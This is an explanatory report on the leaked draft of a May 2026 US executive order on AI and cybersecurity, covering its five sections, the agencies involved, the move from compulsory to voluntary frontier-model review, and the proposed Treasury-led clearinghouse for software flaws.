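# The leaked draft of Trump's May 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity

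## What was the draft, and how did it become public?

The draft, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", was an executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) and cybersecurity that US President Donald Trump planned to sign on 21 May 2026. Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony, and the news organisation Politico published the seven-page text the next day. The draft would have given federal agencies one or two months to start strengthening the country's cyber defences. AI developers could have chosen to give the government their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with anyone else outside the company. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

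The full text appears in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. It has five sections:

1. "Purpose": a statement of policy. The United States leads in AI because it refuses to overburden the industry with rules, but advanced AI raises security concerns that agencies must handle together.
2. "Upgrading American Systems for Advanced AI": six tasks, each due within 30 or 60 days, for defending military, civilian and critical private systems. One is to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the finding and fixing of software flaws.
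3. "Secure Frontier Model Deployment": secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for early government access to the strongest of them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.
4. "Protection Against Criminal Actors": an instruction to the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under laws that already exist.
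5. "General Provisions": standard closing clauses. The order depends on available funds, for example, and gives nobody a right to sue over it.

### Why an unsigned order has no force

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to officials of the executive branch. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, traces an order's legal force to the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or to powers that Congress has delegated. An order mostly affects private companies indirectly. *Presidential Directives* (2019), also from the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order can affect private citizens by changing how officials carry out the law. The draft likewise directs every instruction to a cabinet secretary, an agency head or a government committee, and none to an AI company.

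President John F. Kennedy set the procedure for making an executive order in *Executive Order 11030* (1962). A proposed order goes first to the Office of Management and Budget, in the president's executive office. The Attorney General then reviews its form and legality, and the Office of the Federal Register checks it for clerical errors before it reaches the president. Presidents have skipped these steps for important orders without legal consequence, according to Richards. An order still needs the president's signature. The American Bar Association defines an executive order as a "signed, written, and published directive", and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, receives the text only after the president signs it.

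The draft was not binding. Its deadlines would have run from "the date of this order", which was written only as "May XX, 2026".

### The agencies involved

The draft would have given most of the work to security agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's codes, would have decided which AI models were powerful enough to be covered. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which the draft calls the Department of War. The Trump administration adopted that name as a secondary title in September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

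The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, has called it the nation's lead cyber agency. Trump had cut its funding and staff well before the draft gave it new duties. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, coordinates cyber policy. Congress created it in January 2021 and made its director the president's principal adviser on the subject, according to *Leadership Is Needed to Address Cybersecurity Threats and Challenges*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

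The Treasury would have led the clearinghouse for software flaws, an odd role for the department that manages the government's finances. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, found the reason unclear but suggested that it might be the large role Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken on in AI policy that spring.

The draft lists the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, among the people to consult, but it does not mention NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests AI models by agreement with their developers, often before release. It had completed more than 40 such evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This work was the closest thing the government already had to the early access that the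 draft proposed.

### The models that changed the administration's mind

Trump took office opposed to AI rules, and on the first day of his new term he rescinded President Biden's AI order, which had asked developers to run safety evaluations. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, published on 5 May 2026, recalls both episodes and attributes the change of course to a new class of models that find security flaws with great speed and precision.

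The first of these was Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's own makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos could also exploit the flaws it found. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally, and instead gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first.

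Those claims came from the model's developer, but a government laboratory soon tested the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. Mythos could attack a small, poorly defended system if someone first gave it access to the network.

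US officials acted before that result. On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of several of the largest US banks at short notice to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later. It also quoted Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, as saying that Anthropic had agreed to withhold the model from the public until officials had "figured everything out".

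An understanding with one company was not enough for long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, finished the same 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). With so few runs, the difference between two successes and three means little. On 7 May OpenAI began offering a variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the variant as not much more capable than GPT-5.5 but less likely to refuse requests for security work. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, two American companies had models of roughly this strength and had chosen different rules for who could use them. The New York Times had already reported on 4 May that the White House was considering an executive order.

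### How the text came out

Published accounts of the leak give different dates. PPC Land (2026), a trade site for the marketing industry, gives "Tuesday, May 20" for the first briefings and "Thursday, May 22" for the planned signing, but in 2026 those dates fell on a Wednesday and a Friday. The Washington Times (2026) dated its report on the published draft Friday 22 May, which puts the briefings on Tuesday 19 May and the cancelled signing on Thursday 21 May.

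The White House began giving industry officials details of the order on the night of Tuesday 19 May, according to four people familiar with the discussions cited in Politico's *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026). The next day it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony on Thursday afternoon. Axios' *Scoop* described the order's main contents that same Wednesday. Its reporters had a summary of the order, which a second source had confirmed.

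The Politico report appeared at 6:15 on Thursday morning and said the order could come that day. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." More details of the order's contents emerged with news of the postponement, from CNN's Gold and Holmes, in *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I*, and from CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The CyberScoop article reported that a draft had been circulating for the previous 24 hours.

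Politico published the document itself at 11:26 a.m. Washington time on Friday 22 May, in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026). Axios (2026) also posted the draft that day, "as it stood" before Trump withdrew it. Gizmodo printed a full transcript. It had received a copy from a source with knowledge of the negotiations, and said the text seemed to have leaked "far and wide". None of the three outlets named its source.

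### What the briefings got wrong

Until that Friday, the public knew about the order only from what people had told reporters, and some of the reported details were wrong. Axios wrote of "at least two sections" and CNN of two, one on cybersecurity and one on covered frontier models, the draft's term for AI systems whose hacking ability passes a government threshold. The draft has five sections, and neither report mentioned the one on criminal prosecution. Axios also reported that developers would share models "at least 90 days" before public release, but the draft's wording is "up to 90 days" before release to selected partners. CNN reported that the clearinghouse would look for flaws in unreleased AI models, whereas the draft assigns it software vulnerabilities in general.

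Loose retelling could explain all of this, as could changes between versions, since CNN's sources spoke of "one version" of the order and "one draft version". CyberScoop spoke to a former official who had seen the latest draft, and its report came closer on who would do what. It said the NSA would handle classified evaluations and the Treasury would lead an exchange of information with the defenders of critical infrastructure.

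The draft does not show who argued for what. CNN reported that some AI companies wanted a review period of about 14 days instead of 90, but nothing in the text confirms or contradicts that. Claims about the bargaining still rest on anonymous sources, as they did before the leak.

### Is it authentic?

The White House did not confirm at the time that the draft was authentic. An official told Axios on 20 May that discussion of potential executive orders was "speculation", and the White House did not immediately answer Gizmodo's request for comment. These responses are weak evidence of whether the draft was authentic. In November 2025, a White House official gave FedScoop much the same reply about another leaked AI draft, on state AI laws, and Trump signed an order on that subject the following month.

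The best evidence that the leaked draft was genuine is the final order of 2 June. The text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) in the Federal Register has the same title and five section headings as the draft, lists the same tasks in the same order, and repeats long passages word for word. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, judged the two "nearly identical". So did Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, who noted one substantive change, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Politico had published the draft eleven days before Trump signed the order. A forger could have guessed the themes from that week's press reports, but not whole paragraphs of the final wording.

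Other evidence also suggests that the draft is authentic, but it is weaker. The draft has the title and the citation of presidential authority that Kennedy's 1962 order requires. It also looks unfinished, with a blank date and, in Gizmodo's transcript, two consecutive clauses numbered (ii), which are numbered (ii) and (iii) in the signed order. A forger could imitate all of that, and the double numbering may be Gizmodo's typing error. Publication by three outlets is also some evidence of authenticity, although their copies may all come from a single leak.

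It is less certain that this was the exact version prepared for Trump's signature. Politico and Axios both presented it as that version, but CNN's sources had described more than one draft, and the transcript is dated only to the month. Any differences were probably small, because little changed between the published text and the one Trump signed.

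## How did compulsory review become voluntary?

The White House considered compulsory review of AI models in early May 2026 and backed away from it within days. On 4 May the New York Times reported that a formal government review of new models was among the options. On 6 May a senior adviser compared the idea on television to drug approval. On 8 May people who knew of the draft order told Bloomberg that it would not require government approval. The text that Trump declined to sign on 21 May made review voluntary. Nobody has published a version that would have compelled companies to act, so what is known about the change comes mostly from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters.

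### Four kinds of review

Reporters used "vetting", "review" and "testing" for at least four different arrangements:

1. Approval before release. A developer would have to submit each new model, and the government could keep it off the market.
2. Compulsory early access. A developer would have to hand over the model before release, but the government could not stop the release.
3. Early access as a condition of government contracts. A developer could refuse, but would then lose the government as a customer.
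4. Voluntary access. A developer could refuse and lose nothing.

Companies worried most about needing government approval. Daniel Castro leads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta help to fund. In Politico's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), he warned that if one company got approval and its competitor did not, the competitor could lose weeks or months of access to the market. Giving the government early access to models without the power to block their release would have removed that danger, but companies would still have had to trust the government with valuable unreleased models.

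Either kind of compulsion would have gone further than the Biden order that Trump had revoked. That order required developers of risky systems to share safety test results with the government, according to Arab News' *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports* (2026). The companies ran the tests themselves and did not have to hand over the models.

CAISI already had voluntary access to companies' models, and it announced new testing partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI in the same week that talk of compulsory review began, as Goldman reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026).

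### The first reports

The Times article, Mickle, Barnes and Frenkel's *White House Considers Vetting A.I. Models Before They Are Released* (2026), described a plan for an executive order to create a working group of technology executives and government officials, which would then examine several kinds of oversight. One was a formal review of new models, perhaps like a system under development in Britain, in which several government bodies check that models meet safety standards. White House officials had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of these plans the week before.

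The order described in that account would not itself have imposed a review. Summaries of the article soon made the plan sound firmer. For example, AFP reported in *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) that the administration was "considering requiring" government oversight.

Axios, citing the Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release. Officials said the administration wanted to avoid blame for a devastating cyberattack, but was also asking whether the new models could be useful to the Pentagon and the spy agencies. One US official told Politico that early access would let intelligence agencies study and exploit the tools before Russia and China knew what the tools could do. The government needs to see a model early for that purpose, but a power to block its release adds little.

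On the same day, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that ONCD, the White House cyber office, was discussing a different proposal, a framework that would require the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. This testing would have been compulsory, but it would not have restricted what companies could sell to the public. Two sources said the framework was fairly far along, and one said work on it had begun before the Mythos announcement. The draft of 21 May has no such requirement. The closest thing in it is the role it gives the NSA, a Pentagon agency.

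Politico reported on 5 May that the White House was considering a vetting system that could require companies to go through the government before releasing a model. The next morning Hassett, the National Economic Council director, publicly confirmed that such a review was under discussion, apparently the first senior official to do so. He told Fox Business that officials were "studying, possibly" an order under which potentially dangerous models would go through a process and be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before its maker can sell it, so the comparison implies approval, though Hassett did not mention approval in the quoted remarks and was describing something under study.

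### The retreat

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that night that Trump and his administration "are not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). She also promised an effort that "empowers America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". The post was only the fourth on an account she had opened the week before.

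In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) called the post a rebuke to Hassett. It probably was, since a government that approves models one at a time could easily favour one company over another, as Castro feared. But in the published quotations, Wiles mentioned neither Hassett nor pre-release review. She may also have had Anthropic in mind. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March, and Bloomberg noted that people were asking whether the administration would end that feud.

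An anonymous official was more direct the next day, telling Politico that Hassett's remarks had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted "partnership" with companies, not "government regulation". The official said only "one or two people" were intent on regulation. Politico presented these comments as an attempt to soothe the industry, so the official had a reason to understate how many people wanted regulation.

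Other sources that day described officials as more evenly divided. The White House had worked on several draft orders and was still debating which should reach Trump, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, an article for the conservative news site the Daily Signal. Some officials preferred a light touch, and others wanted to vet new models aggressively. Some wanted to require companies to submit models before release as a condition of government contracts. Mitchell did not name the sources, but they expected one or more orders within two weeks, and the signing was planned for exactly two weeks later.

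Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) followed on 8 May. Its sources described a draft that would bring AI companies into existing programmes for sharing information about cyber threats, but would not require government approval for the most advanced models. According to the headline, the order also omitted mandatory tests. Neither the headline nor the sources' description ruled out a condition in government contracts.

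People outside the White House could not tell whether the matter was settled, and it may not have been. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) recounts that on the same Friday a lobbyist told Politico "there is no clarity" because White House factions disagreed. They disagreed partly about who would do the testing. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, describes a fight between Commerce Department officials and national security aides over a bigger role for the intelligence agencies. Whichever agency won might still have no power to make companies cooperate.

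Axios reported that by 18 May even officials who supported testing had backed away from the idea that the government should approve models. The next day, ONCD briefed the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI. A second Daily Signal article, Mitchell's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026), then described the current draft as offering only voluntary vetting. According to Mitchell's sources, the draft also put off deciding what to do if the government found a model dangerous. That is hard to decide when the government has no power over release.

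*White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Srivastava, 2026), a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, gave a less clear account of the briefing. It described a "voluntary framework" under which developers "would be required to notify" the government before major releases. The draft that Politico published two days later contains no duty to notify anyone. The requirement may have applied only to companies that chose to join, officials may have cut it later, or the phrase may be a mistake. On the morning of the planned signing, Wendler and colleagues still called it a "key question" whether the order would require review, although their sources described voluntary review.

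### The campaign for compulsory testing

Some of Trump's supporters were calling for government approval of AI systems while officials were abandoning the idea. More than 60 people, including former White House strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter to Trump organised by Humans First, a conservative group. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported that around three dozen of the signatories were church leaders and that the group sent the letter on Friday 15 May. It became public the following Monday.

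The letter asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before their deployment. It compared them with nuclear materials, which governments strictly control, and with aircraft, which need certification, according to Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). The signatories did not trust AI companies to police themselves. They asked for much more than the executive order contained, although Gizmodo later described the letter as urging Trump to sign the order. The letter arrived a week after Bloomberg reported that the draft did not require approval, and the published text shows no sign that the letter changed anything.

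Supporters of compulsory review could also cite a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, conducted on 7 May for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Among voters, 82% supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral, according to the institute's *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*. Support was 90% among Trump voters and 79% among those who voted for the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris.

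The result is often cited as evidence for more than it can show. The institute's article paraphrases the question in its text rather than quoting it, and the paraphrase does not distinguish compulsory from voluntary vetting. People who wanted the government to be able to ban a model and people who wanted companies to volunteer for tests could both have answered yes. Mitchell nevertheless applied the 82% to an earlier draft that required early access, a narrower proposal than the one in the paraphrase. Presenting vetting as a White House policy may also have affected the answers. When YouGov asked about evaluating AI for national security without mentioning the White House, support was 88% and was equal among Trump and Harris voters.

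In a second poll, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. Kahn reported that 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. Support for blocking may have been higher because that question covered only models presumed to be a threat. The institute released the poll on 22 May, the day after Trump called off the signing, so it cannot have influenced the draft.

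The letter and the polls are not independent signs of public demand. Michael Toscano, who co-wrote the Institute for Family Studies article, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute both signed the letter, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The polls' margins are still too large to dismiss because of this overlap. They are good evidence that voters liked the idea of safety testing, but weaker evidence of how much compulsion they wanted.

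### The May draft was already voluntary

Some outlets have written as if Trump rejected a mandatory order in May and signed a voluntary one in June. Quartz wrote that the order postponed on 21 May "would have required" companies to give the government previews of their models. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* contrasted the June order with "the 90-day mandatory testing the earlier draft proposed". The public had not seen the May text when Quartz wrote about it, but anyone could read it by the time Trump signed the June order.

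The draft directs agencies to "design a voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" share their models, and it disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement. The word "shall" in Section 3, which may have misled some readers, applies to agencies, which would have had to build the framework even if no company ever used it. Lennett described both the May and June texts as voluntary and dated the talk of an "FDA for AI" to before the May draft.

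The framework was already voluntary in the May draft, which also contained the signed order's sentence against mandatory licensing, word for word. Axios may have encouraged the mistaken belief that the draft made review compulsory. Its article *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), published on the day of the June signing, said the cancelled version had "stricter requirements". It also cited a source who credited David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, with securing a voluntary framework "as some pushed to make it mandatory". According to a source, Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for the language against mandatory licensing.

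Both accounts can be true if the argument over compulsion started again after 21 May. Politico's sources described three camps in the White House late that month, and TechCentral.ie (2026) relayed that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael were pushing for tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. In the final negotiations, Sacks may therefore have defended a voluntary framework that was already in the text.

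### The earlier versions

It is not known how many versions came before the draft, or who wrote them. Reports in early May described approval as an option under study, and the contract condition as something some officials wanted. Of the reports discussed here, only Mitchell's article of 20 May links compulsory access to a written draft, and it gives no date for that draft. Tech Policy Press refers to a draft "rewritten to forbid mandatory licensing", which implies an earlier text without the prohibition, but that text could have omitted licensing rather than required it.

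The reason for the change is also uncertain. Industry objections, Wiles's opposition and lobbying by Sacks and Baasch all worked against compulsory review, but no published document shows which mattered most. According to Kahn, OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, so the final text suited at least two of the companies it was meant for.

Even the best description of a compulsory draft is ambiguous. Mitchell wrote that it required "government officials to have early access to new AI models". This could mean that the draft compelled developers to hand over their models, or that it only ordered agencies to arrange access by agreement.

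## What would the cybersecurity section have required?

Section 2 of the draft would have given federal officials six cybersecurity tasks, five due within 30 days of signing and one within 60. Civilian agencies would have had to improve their defences. Hospitals, banks and utilities would only have been offered help, and AI companies could have chosen not to take part. Section 4, a single paragraph on crime, would have changed federal prosecutors' priorities but not the law. The signed order repeats both sections almost word for word, so lawyers' later analysis of it also applies to the draft.

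### The six tasks

The transcript that Gizmodo published assigns the tasks as follows:

| Clause | Responsible official or body | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending national security systems | 30 days |
| 2(b) | Secretary of War | Give priority to defending the department's own information systems | 30 days |
| 2(c) | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA | Issue Binding Operational Directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand AI-enabled defensive tools and help others obtain security tools | 30 days |
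| 2(d) | Secretary of the Treasury | Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with willing companies | 30 days |
| 2(e) | Director of the Office of Management and Budget | Determine whether any federal grant programmes have money for developers of AI that detects software flaws | 30 days |
| 2(f) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring and placement of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme | 60 days |

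The first three tasks are separate because different authorities protect different government computers. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* (2020) defines a national security system as one that an agency or its contractor uses for purposes such as intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. Systems that hold classified information also count, but ordinary payroll and personnel systems generally do not. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency group, sets security policy for national security systems. The Department of War also runs many ordinary networks, which the draft covers in a separate clause. CISA protects the civilian agencies' systems.

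The instructions for military and national security systems are vague. Both clauses call for "appropriate and expeditious action consistent with the purpose of this order", but neither names specific measures or requires a report on the results. A department could have complied by giving its existing cyber defence plans higher priority, and an outsider would have struggled to tell whether anything had changed. CISA's task was more concrete, because the directives it would have issued have legal force.

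### What is a Binding Operational Directive?

A Binding Operational Directive requires federal agencies to protect their information systems from a known or suspected threat. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue directives under a 2014 law, and CISA administers them. They bind only the executive branch, not state governments or private companies. They also do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, as CISA's *BOD 25-01* explains.

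*BOD 25-01*, a directive on the security of cloud services, required agencies to list the cloud accounts it covered by 21 February 2025, install CISA's assessment tools by 25 April and adopt a set of mandatory security settings by 20 June. An agency that departs from one of those settings has to explain why.

Agencies do not always comply fully with cybersecurity directives. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) examined a 2015 directive that gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet. Over four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 such flaws on time, or roughly 70%. GAO still judged this an improvement, since agencies had faced no such requirement before. It was more critical of a later directive on the government's most important systems, under which Homeland Security completed only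 about half of the required assessments. The department also lacked a strategy for checking agencies' self-reported compliance.

The law requires Homeland Security to consult NIST on any directive that implements NIST's standards, but GAO found that the department often contacted NIST only a week or two before issuing one. The 30-day deadline could have made this problem worse. Clause 2(c) does not list NIST among the offices for CISA to consult.

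### Orders for agencies, offers for hospitals

Clause 2(c) would also have required CISA to make security tools and services easier to get. The offer was open to federal agencies, to state and local governments, and to organisations that run critical infrastructure, with "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" as examples. Of these, CISA can issue directives only to the federal agencies, so the others could have declined the tools and services.

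Before the leak, Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) reported that the order would "shore up cybersecurity systems across the country" at places like hospitals and banks. The draft had that aim, but it would not have required hospitals to improve their security, and it set aside no money to help.

The most unusual part of the offer was that the tools could include covered frontier models "where appropriate". A small utility might then have searched its own network for weaknesses with the same kind of AI system that officials feared attackers would use. The draft does not specify who would have decided what was appropriate. It also would not have given CISA the power to make developers supply their models, and in May 2026 developers were choosing their own customers for their strongest hacking tools. CISA itself was not among the agencies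 that first received access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

### How would the clearinghouse have handled a flaw?

The draft describes the clearinghouse in one sentence. It would have coordinated and "deconflicted" the search for software vulnerabilities, found and validated them, and then coordinated and prioritised their repair and the distribution of patches. Suppose free software for opening compressed files has a serious flaw, and a rural hospital, a community bank and a federal agency all use products that contain that software.

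1. An AI company volunteers to scan the software with its newest model. The model reports that a specially made file would let an attacker run commands on any computer that opened it.
2. A large bank was about to scan the same software. The clearinghouse tells the bank that someone else is already doing so, and the bank scans a different program instead.
3. Specialists build such a file and open it on an isolated computer, because AI models sometimes report flaws that are harmless or do not exist. The attack works, so the flaw is real.
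4. The clearinghouse ranks the flaw near the top of its list. An attacker could exploit it by email, and thousands of organisations use the software.
5. The volunteers who maintain the software write a patch, perhaps with the AI company's help. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until the patch is ready.
6. The patch goes to the companies whose products contain the software, and they send updates to the hospital, the bank and the agency. Speed matters at this point, because attackers can study a patch to work out what it repairs.

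The draft lists these functions but not the procedure, so the details are guesses. The functions are close to those of the clearinghouse the government launched in July as Gold Eagle (White House, 2026). Gold Eagle takes in reports from AI tools, checks them and removes duplicates, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. It then discloses the flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used.

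The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) compared the proposed government clearinghouse to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. That project relies on one company's model, whereas the clearinghouse could have combined findings from several competing developers and spared them from scanning the same code.

A patch protects only those who install it. CISA could have ordered the federal agency in the example to install the patch by a certain date, but it could only have advised the hospital to do so. A hospital with a small technical staff might have remained exposed for weeks after the patch revealed the flaw to attackers.

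Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, argues that repairing security flaws has become the main bottleneck. In *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order*, she writes that reports of flaws on HackerOne's platform rose 92% in a year while repairs lagged far behind. HackerOne sells services that help organisations handle these reports and the repair backlog, so it has an interest in the argument. But the example also supports it, because AI speeds up the search for flaws far more than it speeds up a hospital's maintenance schedule. The draft's grant clause directed the Office of Management and Budget to look for money for "advanced AI vulnerability detection" but did not mention repair.

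### What did the draft leave open?

A company that reports a flaw could be sued by customers or investigated by a regulator, and a journalist could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The draft offered no protection against any of this. The main existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from liability when they meet its conditions for sharing threat information with the government, and it exempts that information from public records requests, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains.

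Congress had extended that law only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), so companies could have counted on it for only about four months after the planned signing. K&L Gates, a law firm, warned companies not to assume that the law covered everything they sent to the clearinghouse. Cohen wanted the government to make it an early priority to extend similar protections to flaws found by AI, but Trump could not have changed the statute by executive order.

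The draft did not settle who would pay either. Agencies would have had to work with whatever money Congress had already provided. Clause 2(e) would have required only a check on whether existing grant programmes had funds to spare, so the volunteers in the example might not have been paid for writing their patch.

Another gap is that nothing in the draft would have stopped the NSA from using flaws it learned about through the clearinghouse, which the Treasury would have had to consult the agency in forming. Unrepaired flaws can help the NSA spy on foreign systems.

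The draft clearly let companies choose whether to join, since it calls for "voluntary collaboration". Two public accounts of the draft conflict with the published text. At a Senate hearing on 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that a draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary" on industry's part in the cyber work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the only change was a shorter deadline for creating the clearinghouse, from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), but the published draft already gave the Treasury 30 days. Bessent may have been thinking of the review period for AI models, which fell from 90 days to 30, and Warner may have seen an earlier version.

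### Why would the Treasury have led?

CISA and NIST have usually taken the lead in reviewing serious software flaws and warning the industry about them. Under the draft, CISA would have helped the Treasury with this work, and the clearinghouse clause does not mention NIST. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, a technology industry source questioned why the Treasury was involved and what expertise it had.

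Other reporting supports Frazier and Rozenshtein's guess that the answer lay in Bessent's influence. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) describes a clash between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Its sources said that Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow to address the risks to critical infrastructure and the financial system, and that the two men disagreed about who was responsible for what.

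*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent's concern began with banks, which warned that advanced models could endanger the Federal Reserve systems they use to send each other money. Fedwire, one of those systems, carried more than $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026, and the private alternatives could not carry all of that traffic. A source told Axios that companies and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent as a "sober actor" (*Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). That trust matters in a voluntary scheme because companies have to be willing to hand over embarrassing information.

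All of this explains why Bessent wanted a large role, but it is a weaker argument for putting his department in charge of flaws in hospital and water systems. At a House hearing on 3 June, Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, asked why CISA was not in charge. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, whose department includes CISA, defended the administration's decision. He said that the biggest AI threats were about financial gain, and that CISA and the Treasury would be stronger by combining their separate legal powers.

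The point about legal powers is reasonable, but the one about financial gain is not convincing. Criminals who lock a hospital's computers for ransom also want money, but their motive does not give the Treasury expertise in hospital software. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the department knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response. The Treasury could have drawn on CISA's knowledge, but CISA had lost many of its experts.

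### Did the agencies have enough people?

CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts. The Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), citing press reports, puts the loss at nearly 1,000 people by the middle of that year. Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. The agency was planning to hire more than 300 people, enough to replace about a third of those who had left.

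Axios reported that CISA had no permanent director and had never replaced its chief AI officer. An industry source said companies found it harder to know who at the agency should receive their information. That would have been a problem for a clearinghouse that depended on shared information.

The shortage would have affected some of CISA's tasks more than others. A small team can write a directive. On 10 June, eight days after Trump signed the order, CISA (2026) issued one telling agencies to repair their most dangerous flaws first, though work on it had probably begun much earlier. Helping thousands of small hospitals, banks and utilities choose and use new tools takes far more people. More staff might not have been enough, since some experts had doubted CISA's record on protecting critical infrastructure even before the cuts.

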